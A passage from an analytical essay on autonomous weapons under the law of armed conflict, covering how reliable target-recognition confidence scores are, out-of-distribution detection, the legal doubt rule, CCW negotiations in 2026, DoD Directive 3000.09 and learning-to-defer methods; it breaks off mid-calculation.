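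New methods can reduce the problem. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports calibration errors above 55% when classifiers trained on photographs labeled sketches, and a correction that often brought them below 15%. But a score 15 points too high would still put a vehicle with a *p* of 0.65 at a threshold of 0.80.

In *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson described a similar experience with a US Air Force target recognition program. The program had been trained to find a single missile in images from a sensor at an oblique angle. Testers then had it look for several missiles in data from another sensor, positioned almost directly above. It was right about 25% of the time, while its stated confidence was 90%. Simpson blamed the training data. Sensors on a munition that circles a road will capture vehicles from many angles, and armies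 have far fewer pictures of enemy missiles than car companies have of pedestrians.

### Unfamiliar objects

If confidence is unreliable in new conditions, the munition could use a separate test to detect those conditions. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. It measures how far an input is from the training data instead of choosing the label that fits it best.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tried this on radar images of military vehicles. The team included researchers from the US Navy and the Air Force Research Laboratory. They trained networks to recognize ten types of vehicle, using simulated images with heavy random noise added. Each network converted an image into a list of 256 numbers before choosing a label. A detector compared that list with the lists for the training images, and flagged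 the new image if even the closest one was unusually far away. They set the distance limit so that the detector would flag about 1% of images like those in training.

The table gives the range of results for four of the networks.

| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
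| Real, from similar angles | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |

The detector flagged every image in two other sets, one of household objects and one of pure noise. This suggests it could help with the combine harvester, at least if the harvester looks strange enough on the sensor.

The detector was much less useful for predicting mistakes about the vehicles themselves. The networks were most accurate, or nearly so, on the noiseless simulated images, yet the detector flagged about half or more of them. A munition that aborted on every flagged image would often have aborted when the classifier was right. It would also have missed many errors. Among the real images from similar angles that the detector did not flag, between 8% and 24% had the wrong label. The flagged images in that set did have more errors, but Rainey and colleagues concluded that the detector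 was a poor substitute for knowing whether the classifier could do its job.

Detectors also need time and computing power. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (Almansour and Tonguz, 2026) compared three free software tools on images of the kind that drones collect, and found a trade-off between how well they detected changes and how quickly they responded. A slow detector may be acceptable while the munition is circling but would be of little use in the final dive.

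### Resemblance and legal status

Even if all these problems were solved, and 95% of the vehicles with a score of 0.95 were launchers, a score would still only concern what a vehicle is. The legal question may be what people are using it for, or whether they have stopped fighting.

Trabucco and Heller's *Beyond the Ban* divides the identification of a civilian truck into four steps. The attacker must recognize that the object is a vehicle, that it is a truck and not a tank, that it is a civilian truck, and that it is carrying building supplies and not ammunition. The first three steps concern appearance, but the fourth concerns present use, which a camera may not reveal. If the software is 95% certain that a truck is of a type the enemy uses to move ammunition, but only 60% of those trucks are carrying any, the probability that this one is a military objective is at most 0.57. A munition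 that compared 0.95 with its threshold would be using the probability that the truck is of that type, not the probability that it is a military objective.

Anti-radiation missiles, a simpler weapon, show the same gap. According to *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, they generally home in on the strongest radio source in their search area and cannot tell a civilian source from a military one. Such a missile can detect a civilian transmitter perfectly and still hit the wrong target. The article argues that users are to blame if they fire these missiles where both kinds of transmitter are present, because the result is predictable. That seems right, and it applies equally to a commander who relies on a vehicle recognition score where soldiers and civilians use similar vehicles.

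A target's use can also change after someone has labelled it. On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article, summarized a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. A Chinese news report on the same findings, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), described the outdated intelligence. The US had identified the site as military years earlier, but satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not linked to the main military intelligence database.

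Some staff at US Central Command had expected the Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform made by the American company Palantir, to flag outdated information. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. As of September, the US had not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike.

The case shows what a confidence score can leave out, although an autonomous weapon was not to blame. Software that compared the buildings with an old target file might have found an excellent match, but that would have confirmed the site's location without providing any evidence about who was using it.

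It is harder still to judge whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's guidance, which remains controversial, sets three conditions: the act must be likely to cause enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and the person must intend it to support one side against the other. Vestner thinks an observer can assess the first two objectively, but the third depends heavily on perceived intent. Armed forces will plausibly infer intent from patterns of behaviour, as the US did in "signature strikes" against people whose identities it did not know. A confidence score would then measure how closely someone's movements resemble a list of suspicious ones, and a farmer who walks along the road at night to repair a pump might get a high score.

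Surrender is probably easier to detect, because soldiers surrender in ways meant to be recognized. Trabucco and Heller argue that a machine needs only to recognize a white flag or raised hands, and that machines will eventually do this easily. Vestner mentions trials in which systems identified people who were surrendering. But a munition trained only on vehicles has no label for surrender, so the crew of a launcher could climb down with their hands up without changing the score.

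Since launchers are military by nature, a well-calibrated score may still be a fair measure of the main doubt on the rural road. It is a much worse measure for trucks, buildings and people.

### How much evidence is behind the score

A score of 0.90 from one blurred frame is different from a score of 0.90 after an hour of observation, even if both are calibrated. With one frame, the munition may not have collected enough data. After an hour, it may have a clear view of a long vehicle under a tarpaulin, and its score may be based on many similar cases, nine out of ten of which were launchers.

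If the munition has to decide immediately, the expected loss is the same in both cases, because one vehicle in ten is civilian either way. The difference matters when the munition can look again. Suppose the second pass is 95% reliable, as in the earlier example. If the reading is "lorry", *p* for the vehicle in the blurred frame falls from 0.90 to 0.32. For the vehicle watched for an hour, another pass would mostly repeat what the camera had already recorded and would hardly change *p*.

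An attacker who has only the blurred frame must therefore do more to meet the verification duty, if a second look is feasible. The blurred frame may also be too little evidence to meet Haque's minimum. A single number cannot represent both how likely a target is to be lawful and how much evidence supports that estimate.

Machine learning has a related distinction between doubt caused by noise and doubt caused by gaps in the model's training. Noise means that the image does not contain enough information to settle the question, however good the software is. A gap in training can arise, for instance, when the training images included no lorries of this type. A tarpaulin causes noise, though a new sensor might see through it. More training images would fill the gap, but a munition cannot get them in flight.

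One way to detect ignorance is to train several models on the same task and see whether they agree. Suppose five models each give a vehicle a score of 0.90. Their agreement suggests the doubt comes from the image. For another vehicle, four models give 0.99 and the fifth gives 0.54. The average is also 0.90, but the disagreement suggests at least some of the models have not learned how to deal with this vehicle. A munition that acts only on the average would treat the two vehicles the same.

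Such methods have had mixed results. Lehmann and colleagues averaged the scores of five classifiers built on the same network. This reduced overconfidence somewhat under moderate cloud but left large errors, and for one network it made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. Another method they tried, which represents uncertainty about the classifier itself, roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Models trained on the same images can also share the same gaps, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

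A more practical safeguard would require a minimum amount of observation as well as a minimum score. For example, the munition might have to record a vehicle in sharp focus from at least three angles before it could strike. This rule is crude, but a commander can understand it, and it doesn't depend on the software detecting that it has too little information.

### Deception

An enemy has good reason to interfere with the score. Camouflage can make a launcher look less like one, and a decoy can look more like a launcher than a real launcher does. Calibration describes how often a score was right in past cases, which may not have included anyone trying to distort the score.

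Human observers have the same problem. Trabucco and Heller quote Schmitt and another legal scholar, Jeffrey Thurnher, who reply to critics of autonomous weapons that weaker forces have for centuries pretended to be civilians to avoid attack by people. The attacker may respond by lowering the threshold, which endangers farmers. If launchers start to travel disguised as lorries, a low score no longer shows that a vehicle is harmless, and a commander who wants to catch the launchers will have to strike more real lorries too. Deception then increases both errors, and adjusting the threshold cannot reverse this.

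### What tests can show

A developer can try to avoid these theoretical questions by testing the whole system and counting its mistakes. As with the 100 correctly labelled photographs, a test with no mistakes only puts an upper limit on the plausible error rate. If the munition engages a share *r* of civilian vehicles, the probability that it engages none of the *n* it meets in trials is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

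After 300 error-free trials, the upper limit on the error rate is 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free trials, or about 4,700 trials in total if the munition makes one mistake.

The trials have to be independent. If the tester films 30 lorries 100 times each, the results for each lorry are likely to be similar. In the worst case, the 3,000 images count as only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10%.

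Even a rate of 1 in 1,000 may be less reassuring than it sounds, because it is the share of civilian vehicles the munition meets that it strikes, not the share of its strikes that hit civilian vehicles. If the munition engages 95% of launchers and 5 in 100 vehicles are launchers, about one strike in 51 hits a civilian vehicle. If only 1 in 1,000 vehicles is a launcher, slightly more than half of its strikes hit civilian vehicles.

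The test conditions must also match the conditions of use. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that may work well in a laboratory and jam in a desert. A sandstorm can make a weapon unreliable within an hour, and reliability also depends on the people who use and maintain the weapon. Suppose a military wants separate evidence for summer and winter, day and night, and three viewing angles. That makes 12 combinations, which at 3,000 clean trials each require 36,000 trials, and none of these would cover a new type of lorry or an unfamiliar disguise.

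Simulation can supply many more trials. *Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) presents six sets of simulated aerial images in different weather for studying detectors outside their training conditions. But simulated images may differ from real ones in ways that people do not notice. When Rainey and colleagues trained networks on simulated radar images without added noise, the networks had an average accuracy of only 11–26% on real ones, where guessing among the ten types of vehicle would have given about 10%. Adding heavy noise to the training images raised this to 73–92%, but the researchers needed real images to find the right amount of noise. A test using only simulated images would probably have missed the problem.

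A weapon that continues to learn after testing poses a further difficulty, because the trials apply to an earlier version of its software. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, supports a standard proposed by the military lawyer Alan Schuller, that a learning weapon's compliance with the law must be reasonably predictable. Hua would also require developers to make compliance as predictable as possible. Neither requirement sets a minimum number of trials. Freezing the software before testing, and retesting after each update, would at least make the results apply to the version the military uses.

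### Whether people do better

The strongest reply to these criticisms is that human observers also make mistakes and are often overconfident. If a munition with an imperfect confidence score makes fewer false engagements than soldiers would, refusing to use it could lead to more civilian deaths.

Human error is well documented. According to Trabucco and Heller, friendly fire caused 24% of American casualties in the 1991 Gulf War and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. They also attribute nearly half of all civilian casualties during the war in Afghanistan to human misidentification. That figure presumably covers only attacks by American and allied forces, because roadside bombs and other insurgent attacks killed so many civilians. In one Afghan case, American soldiers saw women and girls cutting grass in an area where US troops had come under attack. The soldiers mistook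 them for men and their sickles for guns, and opened fire, killing one and wounding four, all aged between six and 17.

Trabucco and Heller attribute such errors to stress, tiredness, multitasking, and a bias towards seeing the enemy. A tank gunner expects to meet enemy vehicles, and so notices the features that confirm this. They argue that machines do not get tired and do not have this bias. The point about tiredness is fair, but the point about bias is only partly true, because if half of a classifier's training images show launchers, a similar expectation is built into its scores.

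Most of this evidence measures errors rather than confidence. A soldier who often makes mistakes but usually hesitates first could still be well calibrated. The soldiers who shot at the grass cutters and the crew that killed Zemari Ahmadi in Kabul are better examples of overconfidence, but a few well-known disasters cannot show how often it occurs.

Direct comparisons between people and software are rare. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time using various kinds of imagery. The software of Project Maven, the Pentagon's main program for using AI to analyse such images, was right about 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. The report gave no figure for soldiers in snow. These results date from about 2024, and the software was already improving. Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*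 that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong when American special forces first used it in Somalia.

Kraus also reports that one Maven team member said "the machine can't be worse than a human". Another wrote that the ten civilians in Kabul would have lived if the military had deployed Maven on drone video sooner. Better detection might well have alerted the crew to the child. But the central mistake was about what Ahmadi was doing, and correctly identifying a man, a car and some containers would not have corrected it.

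Comparing accuracy is also not enough, because both people and machines can abstain. Suppose a soldier and a munition each misidentify 10% of the lorries on the road as launchers. The soldier is unsure about most of these and asks for another look. The munition gives most of them a score of 0.97 and strikes. They are equally accurate, but the munition kills more farmers. Munitions that run the same software will also tend to repeat the same mistake with the same type of lorry, whereas soldiers are more likely to make different mistakes.

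Trabucco and Heller call for research to find the situations in which machines comply with the law better than soldiers do. A fair test would give both the same images, including poor-quality ones, and let both decline to answer. It would compare how many civilian vehicles each would have struck and how many launchers each would have left alone.

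## Whether a machine may apply the doubt rule

On the rural road, the commander chooses a threshold and the munition applies it. If the threshold is 0.80 and a vehicle has a *p* of 0.60, the munition treats the vehicle as civilian and flies on, and no person considers that vehicle. Some lawyers think the munition has applied the doubt rule. Others think only a person can apply it, however accurate the software becomes.

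### The case for human judgment

The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks. But it insists that people must decide whether an attack is lawful, including whether the target is a military objective. States and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law has to work through human decisions, and Article 57 addresses some of its duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The argument about autonomous weapons has four steps:

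1. A person must judge whether each attack is lawful.
2. After activation, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes targets without human intervention.
3. The person who activates it must therefore judge in advance every strike it could make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active.
4. Nobody can do this unless the possible strikes are few and predictable.

The ICRC wants a treaty that limits the types of target autonomous weapons may strike, the area and duration of their use, and the number of strikes, and that keeps them away from civilians and civilian objects. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.

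The munition on the rural road would not meet these conditions. The ICRC considers it an indiscriminate attack to activate a weapon against a type of military vehicle when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. In the invented campaign, one strike in eight hits a civilian vehicle when the threshold is 0.80, and one in 20 does when it is 0.95. The commander can foresee mistakes at either threshold, so raising it might not be enough. The commander would have to find an emptier road or use a different weapon.

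The ICRC's position seems too strict if its only objection is to the number of mistakes. Pilots who misidentified one vehicle in 20 would also make foreseeable mistakes, and hardly anyone would call all their attacks indiscriminate. The ICRC could reply that each pilot has at least judged the particular vehicle. Its argument therefore depends on its first step, that a person must make the judgment. The phrase "reasonably be expected" also sets no error rate, so someone must decide whether one mistake in 20 strikes, or one in 1,000, is too many.

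The proposed limits can be useful even to someone who rejects the argument for them. Suppose the commander restricts the search to hours when a curfew keeps nine out of ten civilian vehicles off the road, while the launchers keep moving. If the munition strikes vehicles that look the same as before, it still destroys 35 launchers, but the expected number of civilian vehicles hit falls from five to 0.5, or about one mistake in 71 strikes. Raising the threshold to 0.95 without a curfew would leave one mistake in 20 strikes and let another 16 launchers escape.

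### Sari's reply

Sari divides verification into four parts. The table applies them to the munition.

| Part of verification | On the rural road | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Collecting intelligence before launch and images of vehicles afterwards | People, then the munition |
| Assessing its reliability | Setting the threshold, then comparing each vehicle's score with it | People, then the munition |
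| Legal characterization | Deciding that enemy rocket launchers are military objectives | People |
| Individuation | Confirming that the vehicle about to be hit is a launcher | The munition |

Sari argues that anyone who reserves legal assessments for humans must specify which of these parts they mean. People complete the legal characterization before launch, but they cannot complete the individuation then because the munition has not yet found a vehicle. If the law required humans to finish all four parts before activation, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful. Neither the ICRC nor most states believe this, so Sari concludes that they cannot also maintain that humans may never delegate legal assessments to a machine.

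This is a good argument against holding both views, but it does not show which one to give up. Someone could keep the ban on delegation and accept that autonomous weapons are unlawful. Sari cites Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti, who reached that conclusion in a 2016 book chapter.

The ICRC also has a possible answer. A commander who knows that only enemy launchers can reach a certain track also knows that anything the munition strikes there will be a launcher. That judgment covers every possible target, including the one the munition eventually finds. But it has to be true of each vehicle, not just of the area in general. In 2009, as Sari notes, the ICTY's appeals judges refused to let the Bosnian Serb general Dragomir Milošević justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. They required a case-by-case distinction between civilian and military targets.

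The commander cannot make such a judgment on the open road, because lorries use it too. The ICRC's position is therefore coherent, but it permits autonomous weapons only where few decisions are left to the software.

Sari also argues that nothing in Article 57 reserves verification for humans. The article specifies who has the duty but does not limit the instruments they may use. Sari adds that the French text, "ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque", is not confined to natural persons. The wording is weak evidence, since the negotiators in the 1970s were almost certainly not thinking about software.

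Sari argues, however, that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, the duty to do everything feasible requires commanders to involve them, other things being equal. Suppose the munition can send its images to an operator, who would recognize as civilian four of the five civilian vehicles that reach the threshold of 0.80. If each check takes 20 seconds and few launchers would escape in that time, the commander should use the operator.

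If the enemy jams the link, a human check may not be feasible. Sari would then allow the munition to verify the target alone, as long as it is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. The ICRC is stricter and thinks the commander may then have to use another available weapon that lets a human intervene.

### Whether doubt is a state of mind

Damian Copeland makes a narrower argument in a 2025 book on the legal review of autonomous weapons. As Sari reports it, some rules clearly assume human cognition because they use words such as "recognise" and "doubt". Article 52(3) is the clearest example. The argument seems to be:

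1. Article 52(3) applies "in case of doubt".
2. Doubt is a human state of mind.
3. Software cannot be in that state.
4. A state may therefore require, as a matter of law, that a human perform or directly control the tasks this rule governs.

Sari replies that the rule determines what must happen when the information is inadequate, not who or what must apply it. A system that withholds fire whenever its confidence is below a set level declines to treat the object as a military objective, which is what the presumption requires.

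If doubt is a human state of mind, then nobody is in doubt about the vehicle on the rural road with a *p* of 0.60, because nobody is looking at it. Oddly, the presumption would then not apply, and a commander could avoid the doubt rule by not looking. Copeland could answer that this is why a human has to look. A simpler solution is to say that a target's status is in doubt when the evidence would leave a reasonable attacker unsure. By that test, the vehicle's status is doubtful whether or not anyone is thinking about it.

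Copeland's argument still points to a limit of confidence scores, since people can begin to doubt for reasons that nobody listed beforehand. Suppose the munition gives a vehicle a score of 0.90, but a wedding party is riding on the back. An operator would hesitate immediately, but the passengers might not affect the score.

### Deciding before the case arises

The wedding party illustrates the broader objection that a threshold set before launch is not a judgment about any particular vehicle. The commander who chose 0.80 was thinking about vehicles in general, and the munition only compares two numbers.

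However, armies also set standards in advance for people. Sari notes that NATO doctrine specifies, before any individual target is in view, how accurate and timely detection must be. If this is acceptable for soldiers, choosing a threshold in advance cannot be unlawful in itself.

A soldier who may fire only with reasonable certainty can meet that standard and still hold back because something looks wrong, whereas the munition strikes any vehicle that reaches the threshold. Sari's point about withholding fire is convincing for the vehicles that the munition spares, since the presumption requires only that they be treated as civilian. It does less to justify the strikes, because a vehicle with a score of 0.90 may have some feature that would make a reasonable person doubt its status, and the munition would strike it anyway.

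Extra rules can narrow this gap. For example, the commander could set the munition to hold fire whenever it detects people on the outside of a vehicle. But someone has to think of each rule in advance, and even a long list would not cover every reason for doubt.

In Sari's summary, Lieblich and Benvenisti draw the much broader conclusion that autonomous weapons are unlawful, because the law of armed conflict requires discretion and automated systems cannot exercise it.

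How much discretion the law requires seems to depend on the decision. Weighing harm to civilians against military advantage plainly requires it. On the simplified rural road there are no bystanders, and the main question, whether a vehicle is a launcher or a lorry, is mostly one of fact. The commander has already exercised some discretion by choosing the road, the hours and the threshold. If the argument allowed no exceptions, it would rule out even using a Phalanx gun to shoot down an incoming missile over an empty sea, which is hard to accept.

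The argument is more persuasive when the commander cannot foresee what the weapon will encounter. A commander who launches a Harpy against a known type of military radar can anticipate most of what will trigger it, but one who sends a camera-guided munition over an open road knows much less about the vehicles it will find. In the second case, a decision made before launch is a poorer substitute for one made at the time.

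### Who answers for the threshold

Even if a munition is allowed to apply a threshold, a person must still be responsible for that threshold. The engineer who built the software, the state that approved the weapon and the commander who launched it may all have influenced how the threshold was set.

The engineer is the least likely to have a duty under Article 57, because someone who sets the default threshold to 0.80 when a war is still years away is not planning or deciding upon an attack. If the commander cannot change the setting, the engineer has made an important decision without the duty that normally goes with it, and the commander, who has the duty, can only accept the threshold or leave the munition on the ground. Letting the commander raise the threshold reduces this problem, but the engineer should still have to explain what the score means and where testing found it unreliable.

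Article 36 of the Protocol separately requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC thinks these reviews are important even for states that are not party to the Protocol. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected uses, and must understand it well enough to anticipate how it will behave.

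A reviewer cannot assess a vehicle that the munition has not yet found, but can restrict how commanders use the weapon. The approval might permit use only with a threshold of 0.80 or more, in daylight and clear weather, on roads like those in the tests. The reviewer has little basis for approving use in conditions that the tests did not cover.

A state must also conduct a new review after a modification that alters the weapon's function or effects, according to the ICRC. Changing the threshold could count as such a modification, since lowering it from 0.80 to 0.30 in the invented campaign increases the number of civilian vehicles hit from five to 41. Reviewers could avoid repeated reviews by approving a range of thresholds at the start.

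Software that adjusts its own threshold would be harder to approve. Sari warns that if a weapon changes its target profiles or the level of certainty it requires, it becomes hard to tell whether it is applying a human legal judgment or making a new one. The ICRC considers a weapon probably indiscriminate by nature if learning changes how it applies force during an attack in ways its user did not foresee.

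The commander decides whether to use the munition on a particular road. The 2019 appeal of Radovan Karadžić, the wartime leader of the Bosnian Serbs, provides a test for judging that decision. As Sari describes it, the judges asked whether the attacker could reasonably have believed that the use of the object made an effective contribution to military action. They judged this from the position of the person contemplating the attack, given the information available at the time.

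The test concerns the attacker's beliefs, and software is not an attacker with beliefs of its own. It therefore has to apply to the commander, who has not seen the vehicle. The closest equivalent is whether the commander could reasonably have believed, at launch, that any vehicle reaching the threshold would be a launcher. This extends the judges' test, since they were considering a belief about a particular object. Some cases would be fairly clear:

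- The commander sets the threshold at 0.30. Many of the vehicles the munition strikes will probably be civilian, so the belief is unreasonable. Norway's manual, for example, permits an attack only if the target is more likely than not to be lawful.
- The commander uses 0.80 under heavy cloud, knowing that the tests covered only clear weather. The number is the same as in the approved conditions, but the commander has no good reason to trust it.
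- The manufacturer conceals poor results under cloud. The commander's belief may be reasonable, and most of the blame moves to the manufacturer, and to the reviewer if a proper review would have discovered the problem.

A commander who chooses 0.80 in the approved conditions is harder to judge. The commander has reason to believe that each vehicle struck is probably a launcher, but also knows that about one strike in eight will hit a civilian vehicle. An operator who saw the images might have rejected some of those vehicles. Without a data link, the images were not available to the commander, so the test could excuse a mistake that an operator would have noticed.

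This would reward commanders for knowing less. It would be better to ask first whether launching without a link was reasonable. If a suitable munition with a link was available, the commander should have to justify not using it. If none was available, a tribunal could ask whether the commander did enough to make mistakes unlikely, for example by waiting for the curfew.

Since the test comes from a criminal case, it mainly helps decide whether an individual is to blame. A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to the conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. Using software to choose the target would not remove that responsibility.

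### What states have agreed

Governments have discussed these questions for years in a group of experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The group works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement.

A June 2026 draft required states to use autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law of armed conflict. It called for human judgment and control, but not constant direct control. One paragraph required "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari points out that this could mean either that a human must make every legal assessment, or only that a human must answer for assessments that a machine helps to carry out. The draft therefore left the dispute about delegation unresolved. It stated more clearly that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines".

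A July version prohibited the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as the law requires, and it required testing in realistic and varied conditions. A draft from December 2025 had also restricted autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military objectives by nature, but the July version dropped this limit. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to restore it.

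The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. In the agreed elements, as summarized in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the group asks states to place appropriate limits on target types, duration, area and the scale of operations. The group also calls for measures against biased data and against people relying too heavily on a machine's judgment.

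Under the elements, states should also make it possible, where feasible, to deactivate or disable the weapon. This would help on the rural road if an operator learned that refugees had just turned onto it. But it does not determine how much doubt should make the munition hold fire by itself, and the words "where feasible" allow for munitions that nobody can recall.

The treaty's parties met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do next. The United States had proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could update such a document more easily as technology changed, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other states wanted to negotiate a new protocol, with a draft ready in 2027. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of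 a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

The supporters did not get a mandate to negotiate. 日本時事新聞 reported that the conference's final document endorses the elements and instructs the experts to turn them into a full text, without deciding whether it will be binding. The experts will meet for ten days a year and report in 2028. Their report must recommend a legal status for the text, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weakened agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also described the result as minimal.

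The outcome was still a small advance, because the experts' previous task was only to identify elements for a possible text. The ICRC called the outcome a missed opportunity. A treaty has more support in the UN General Assembly, where states can adopt resolutions by majority vote. On 29 October, one of its committees voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a draft resolution urging the convention's parties to start negotiations.

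The experts' 2028 recommendation will need consensus too. Even if states then adopt a binding protocol, it will apply only to those that join. The five states that voted against the October resolution were the United States, Russia, North Korea, Belarus and Israel, whose companies make the Harpy and the SPICE-250.

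## What the system does after it abstains

A machine that reads printed characters can leave a smudged 8 to a clerk and move on to the next character. But when the munition on the rural road abstains from striking a vehicle, it is still armed and burning fuel, and the vehicle is still moving. The munition's designers have to decide in advance what it will do next.

### Abort, suspend or defer

The munition can abort the attack, suspend it, or defer to an operator.

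| Choice | What the munition does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Abort | Leaves the vehicle alone, then searches for another or ends its mission | Enough control to turn away, and eventually a safe place to come down |
| Suspend | Circles and decides later | Fuel, time and a clear view of the vehicle |
| Defer | Sends images and waits for an answer | A working link and a free operator, plus fuel, time and a clear view while it waits |

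Deferring usually includes suspending, because the munition has to keep the vehicle in view until the answer arrives. Suppose the munition has fuel for ten more minutes, but the vehicle will reach a forest in four. The munition can defer if the operator needs three minutes to answer, but if the operator first spends two minutes on another image, the answer will come after the vehicle has disappeared. A "yes" would then be of little use, because the munition would have to identify the vehicle again when it came out of the trees.

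During the final dive, the munition has no time to defer to a human or suspend the attack. It can only abort, and only while it can still steer away. A designer who wants a human to settle doubtful cases must therefore make the munition refer them to the human before it dives.

Aborting has the fewest requirements, so it is the natural fallback when the other two options are impossible. It can still cause harm. A munition that cannot land has to crash somewhere, so its designers need to give it a way to disarm itself or find empty ground.

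### Directive 3000.09

The United States has had a written policy on this since 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), which replaced the original version in January 2023, requires testing to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. A weapon that cannot do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

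*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) compares the 2012 version of the policy with the new one. The 2012 version limited only the duration of an engagement, while the new one adds a geographic limit and leaves room for other constraints. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 version, concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and space. But the new testing requirement is softer than the one in the 2012 version, which said that tests should "ensure" the result.

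The clause does not mention doubt about a target's identity. A munition still inside its search area and time limit could strike a vehicle with a *p* of 0.60 without obviously breaching the clause, although the strike might breach the law. A commander could close this gap by making a minimum *p* one of the operational constraints. The munition would then have to stop or get operator input whenever a vehicle's *p* was below the minimum.

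The clause is more helpful when the situation has changed since launch. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The article leaves open whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one. The clause suggests that they should stop or request input, because the commander intended an attack on a formation that no longer exists.

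The directive also sets a limit on caution. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives, not as "never engaging targets".

This wording may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum mainly aims to speed up the military's use of AI. It also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. That would be difficult with a munition that has lost its link.

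Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary that month about the risks of a rapid update. Gallego (2026) pointed out that existing procedures ensure that weapons "allow for termination" and asked what would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. According to his office, he also asked how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from firing on American troops.

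### Learning to defer

The directive allows a weapon to end the engagement or ask an operator, but doesn't specify when each is better. The simplest policy, asking whenever the software is unsure, assumes that the operator will do better on those cases, which is often untrue.

*Predict Responsibly* (2018), by David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel, introduced a method called learning to defer. Developers train the model using a record of a human's decisions, so that it learns to hand over the cases where the human's answer is likely to be better than its own.

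Suppose the munition meets 200 vehicles in an hour and can refer 40 of them to an operator.

| Vehicles | Number | Software correct | Operator correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 120 | 95% | 95% |
| Under tarpaulins | 40 | 60% | 60% |
| Carrying long pipes | 40 | 80% | 95% |

If the software labels everything, it makes 30 mistakes: six about the vehicles in plain view, 16 about those under tarpaulins and eight about those carrying pipes. It is least certain about the 40 vehicles under tarpaulins, but referring them to the operator leaves the total at 30, because the operator cannot see through a tarpaulin either. Referring the vehicles with pipes instead reduces the total to 24, even though the software is more confident about them.

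Neither the software nor the operator can identify the vehicles under tarpaulins, so the munition should observe them from another angle if that might help, and otherwise abort. Learning to defer therefore helps separate doubts that a person can resolve from those that require more information.

Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave the method a firmer mathematical basis in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020). If all mistakes are equally bad, the best rule is to defer when the human is more likely to be right than the model's most probable label. To teach a classifier this rule, they added an extra output, "defer". Training rewards the classifier for choosing the correct label, and also for choosing "defer" on examples that the human got right. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, this training leads to the best rule.

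When mistakes have different costs, asking a human can even make matters worse. Suppose an operator recognizes 95% of civilian vehicles and 90% of launchers, and judges from the image alone. With the earlier costs of 20 for hitting a civilian vehicle and 5 for losing a launcher, the expected loss from following the operator's answer is

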